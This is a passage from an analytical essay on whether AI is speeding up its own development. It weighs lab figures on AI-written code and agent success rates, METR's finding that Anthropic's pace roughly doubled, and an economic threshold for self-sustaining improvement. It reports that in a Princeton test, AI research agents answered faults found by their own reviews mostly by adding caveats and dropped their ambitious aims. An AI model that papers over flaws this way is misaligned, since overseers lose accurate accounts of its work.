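A system could raise the limit by changing the model too. SEAL, which Zweiger and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a language model that updates its weights by training on data it generates. AlphaGo Zero and Braun's chess program had already changed their weights by learning from their own games. People designed the learning method in both programs, and neither program could change it, so playing better did not improve how they learned.

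A change to the weights may damage abilities that nobody tests. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) notes that self-improving systems usually accept an edit because the model rates it as useful or because a single overall score has improved. Suppose training raises a model's programming score from 50 to 70 per cent but lowers its arithmetic score from 90 to 80. The average rises by five points, so a system that checked only the average would keep the change.

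Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite its own training program and use it to produce a better model. They did not try this because training a model takes so much computation.

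## What the AI laboratories' figures show about the loop

The self-editing programs mostly rewrote a scaffold around a fixed model. In AI companies, people and AI agents also work on the training code, the data and the next set of weights, so an improvement can reach the model that helps find the next improvement. In 2026 the companies began to publish figures on this work. Most of the figures measure how much work AI does or how often it succeeds. The strength of the loop depends instead on how much each better model speeds up research.

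### Code, agents and working hours

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese survey of the field, reports that AI writes more than 75 per cent of Google's production code, but that only 11.9 per cent of pull requests (proposed code changes) involved little human interaction.

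These shares are compatible with almost any effect on research. If engineers write as many lines as before and AI adds four times as many, AI writes 80 per cent of the code but may not have saved the engineers any time. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count showing that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But more lines do not necessarily mean better models, especially if people can't review the code quickly enough.

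By OpenAI's count, its agents were working 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher every calendar day by October 2026, eleven times as much as in May. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices, up from $1,500 in September. Both figures measure what goes into research, and a company can raise them by buying more agent time, whether or not the agents discover anything.

Estimates of how much agents help also vary enormously. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study from early 2025 in which AI made experienced programmers less productive, and a 2026 survey in which technical workers thought it made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold gain from Claude Mythos Preview. By October, those using the company's best unreleased model put the gain at about twelvefold, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up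 its own development?*

METR considered the twelvefold figure very weak evidence, because it came from quick, informal polls and because one person's gain does not equal the whole company's. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, its framing and its coarse questions.

OpenAI asked a better question, which was how much researchers would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its computation. If six people with agents can do the work of ten without them, each person is about 1.7 times as productive with agents. The question was hypothetical, but people had to weigh the agents against something they valued, and the resulting figure of 1.7 is much lower than twelve.

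### What agents can do without help

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Agents rarely did high-level planning. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that people still had to step in more than half the time on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

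OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimates how often agents succeeded on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied greatly with the kind of work. Two of the figures below come from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

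| Work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs models for users | 25% |

The agents did best at monitoring and answering questions, and worst at building things that other work depends on. The upward trend in their success is hard to interpret because OpenAI did not give them the same tasks each month. Researchers choose what to delegate, so success could rise without any gain in ability if they have learned which jobs suit an agent. The figures could also understate the gain if researchers have started to hand over harder jobs.

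People also still supply most of the ideas. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers on the main training run said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). That is a small but direct contribution to the quality of a successor. These accounts are researchers' recollections, and nobody has measured how much the ideas improved the model.

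#### Two rejected papers

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes how Peter Kirgis and colleagues, a team based at Princeton, tested whether agents could manage a whole research project. For each of two unpublished AI papers, the team asked the researchers who wrote it to list its main research questions. The team then gave the questions to AI agents, along with computing resources, thousands of dollars to spend on running models, and six days. Since the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have found the answers online or learned them in training.

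The agents handled the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers but dropped them after testing them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day. When their own automated reviews found faults, they mostly added caveats to their existing results. Both agents stopped with more than half of their budget for running models unspent, so a shortage of thinking time did not cause the failures.

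Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the problem. Models have improved since the test, which the team published in July. But the way the agents failed fits comments by OpenAI's researchers, who think they are still better than the models at judging which ideas deserve attention. One researcher had no confidence that this advantage would last.

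### Twice the pace at Anthropic

The figures on code, working hours and success rates don't show whether the models themselves are improving faster. Even if Claude did all of Anthropic's research, the models could still improve at the old rate.

METR's researchers looked for a change in that rate by examining Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and interviewing about fifteen people. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main results of their November report in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that Anthropic had not achieved this by expanding its training runs more quickly.

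METR estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as it used to be, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and by itself would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The twelvefold gain that staff reported may be consistent with this. By Amdahl's law, if people did half of their work twelve times as fast and the rest at the old speed, they would do the whole job about 1.8 times as fast.

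According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR itself cautions that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. The result also depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released. An estimate without the newest of them was 1.7, and Mowshowitz concedes that the results for the public models alone could be read as a single jump with no lasting change in pace.

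Outsiders cannot check the most important evidence, because Anthropic removed most of it from the public report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to speed up. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) notes that the company was about to sell shares to the public. METR takes no payment for its work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, but it accepts access and free use of models from AI companies.

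OpenAI's figures show a much smaller change. On its own version of the same index, leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about a sixth more than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The comparison is rough because METR compared one company with its own past, while Epoch AI's estimate covers the whole industry.

I think METR's report is good evidence that AI has sped up research at Anthropic. But as in Burtsev's model, a faster pace alone does not mean that each gain leads to a larger one.

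### How strong the loop has to be

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues work out when gains return strongly enough to keep accelerating progress. They write A for algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt for the rate at which it improves, and C for AI capability. A better algorithm affects the search for the next one in two ways. It can make the next one easier or harder to find, and it can make AI more capable, which speeds up the search. Progress in A accelerates on fixed outside inputs if

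E₁ + E₂ × E₃ > 1

Each E is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent:

- E₁ is the direct effect of A on dA/dt.
- E₂ is the effect of C on dA/dt.
- E₃ is the effect of A on C.

Suppose A rises by 1 per cent. With E₁ at 0.4, this raises dA/dt by 0.4 per cent directly. With E₃ at 2 and E₂ at 0.25, it also raises capability by 2 per cent, which adds another 0.5 per cent to dA/dt. The total is 0.9 per cent. Because dA/dt has grown by less than A, the percentage growth rate falls. If E₂ were 0.35, the total would be 1.1 per cent and the growth rate would rise. The condition extends the one for r by tracing the gain through AI's capability, without assuming that better software simply means more copies.

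#### Fifteen per cent per point

To apply the condition, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In their data, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They also assume that efficiency and total research effort have both tripled each year, so researchers have had to double their total effort each time efficiency doubled to keep progress steady.

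For the loop to replace that extra effort, a gain of 4.5 points has to double research effort by itself, which is about 15 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so by this calculation it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

The recent gain looks smaller. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more. If the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported is right, productivity doubled every eight points over that range, or rose by about 9 per cent per point.

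Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not sustaining itself yet. They think even 9 per cent is likely too high, because staff tend to overestimate the gain and because research needs computation as well as labour. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries were about a third of the cost of training models. If labour also makes up a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour raises total effort only about 1.6 times, or 3 per cent per point.

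But an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If AI contributed nothing over the first eight points and the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight, productivity then doubled every four points, a rate above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing. The calculation also pairs a survey about one model, Mythos Preview, with the test score of another.

The threshold is just as uncertain. The next table applies their formula to other published estimates of how quickly algorithms improve, with research effort still tripling each year.

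| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Extra research effort needed per point |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, small models) | 42% |
| 3-fold (the figure used in the calculation) | 15% |
| 10-fold (the best guess in *The least understood driver of AI progress*) | 7% |

With the tenfold estimate, a return of 9 per cent would be enough for acceleration, but 3 per cent would not. The required return could also be higher than calculated. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computation used by coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, so total effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. If it grows ninefold while efficiency triples, the required return rises to about 31 per cent. Two of the nine economists, in a note for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

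The calculation also holds chips and data fixed. In practice, a company with a better model can earn more and buy more chips. This second loop, combined with the software loop, could accelerate progress even if the software loop is too weak to do so by itself. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for this case, but it depends on five more elasticities.

#### Better at research, but not at everything

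Cunningham and colleagues also separate "narrow" capability, which helps AI to improve algorithms, from "broad" capability, which is useful elsewhere in the economy. Only narrow capability has to feed back into algorithm research for progress there to keep accelerating. A company could therefore have a self-sustaining loop in tasks with clear scores, such as making training code faster, while its models improved slowly at negotiation or medicine.

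Even within AI research, the loop may stall if AI helps with only part of the work. Suppose training a model takes 100 units of computation, split evenly between two processes, and AI can improve only the second. A tenfold improvement in that process cuts the total to 55, and another tenfold improvement cuts it only to 50.5. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". It would look like the start of a self-sustaining acceleration until AI had made most of the possible savings in the part it could improve.

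Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people who have between 8 and 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but do poorly at complex debugging. OpenAI's agents complete only 35 per cent of the company's four-to-eight-hour tasks by themselves. These figures may conflict because optimisation problems come with a score, which many jobs in a real laboratory lack.

### Near or far

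Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation of METR's results puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on its AI research and development. On that trend, Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, and nearly full automation would be plausible by the end of that year. METR found no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, but its view of the obstacles changed several times during the investigation and it was not confident in this finding.

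Todd's extrapolation is reasonable as a forecast of who will do the work. It is less useful for predicting how much faster the work will go, since the remaining tasks may limit the pace. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks progress is unlikely to stall, and believes it is on a path where efficiency keeps improving while people continue to set the direction.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam takes the opposite view, arguing that well-known forecasts rely on benchmarks whose tasks are tidier than real work. Such forecasts often track how long a task an AI can complete with a given chance of success, measuring length by the time a person would need. When Naam set that chance at 80 per cent and used OpenAI's internal data, task length grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. He concludes that the gap between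 forecasts and real work is widening.

Naam is right to prefer real tasks, and OpenAI's success rates support his view of what the models can do now. The trend he reports is less certain, because it covers only a few months and OpenAI's researchers may have been delegating harder work as the models improved. He also uses little or no data from Anthropic, the company with the strongest evidence of acceleration, because it has not published comparable figures. A standard of 80 per cent success suits jobs that have to go right the first time, but when a quick test can catch the failures, an agent that succeeds one time in twenty can still speed up research, as Karpathy's did.

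### Measurements that would decide it

The most useful missing number is how much extra research each gain in capability gives a company. A company could measure this by randomly giving its newest model to some teams and the previous model to others, with equal numbers of people and chips. If the newer model scored 4.5 points higher, its teams would have to do about twice as much research to reach the threshold of Cunningham and colleagues. The company would need to repeat the trial with each new model, since the trend matters as much as the level. It would also need to count the improvements that survive testing and reach the next model, because teams can write more code and run more experiments without producing more of these improvements.

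A second trial could vary the number of agents and the amount of computation for experiments separately, to test whether more AI labour still helps when chips are scarce. The result would decide between the two models that Whitfill and Wu could not tell apart. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper substitute, in which companies ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both.

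Outsiders could learn a lot from figures that companies already have. Knowing how much computation was used to train each recent model would narrow the estimates of algorithmic progress, and therefore of the threshold. A breakdown of research spending into staff, experiments and agents would show how quickly total effort is growing.

None of these would show whether the gains extend beyond tasks with clear scores. Researchers could check this by repeating the Princeton test with each new generation of models, using new unpublished papers and reviewers who do not know which versions an AI wrote.
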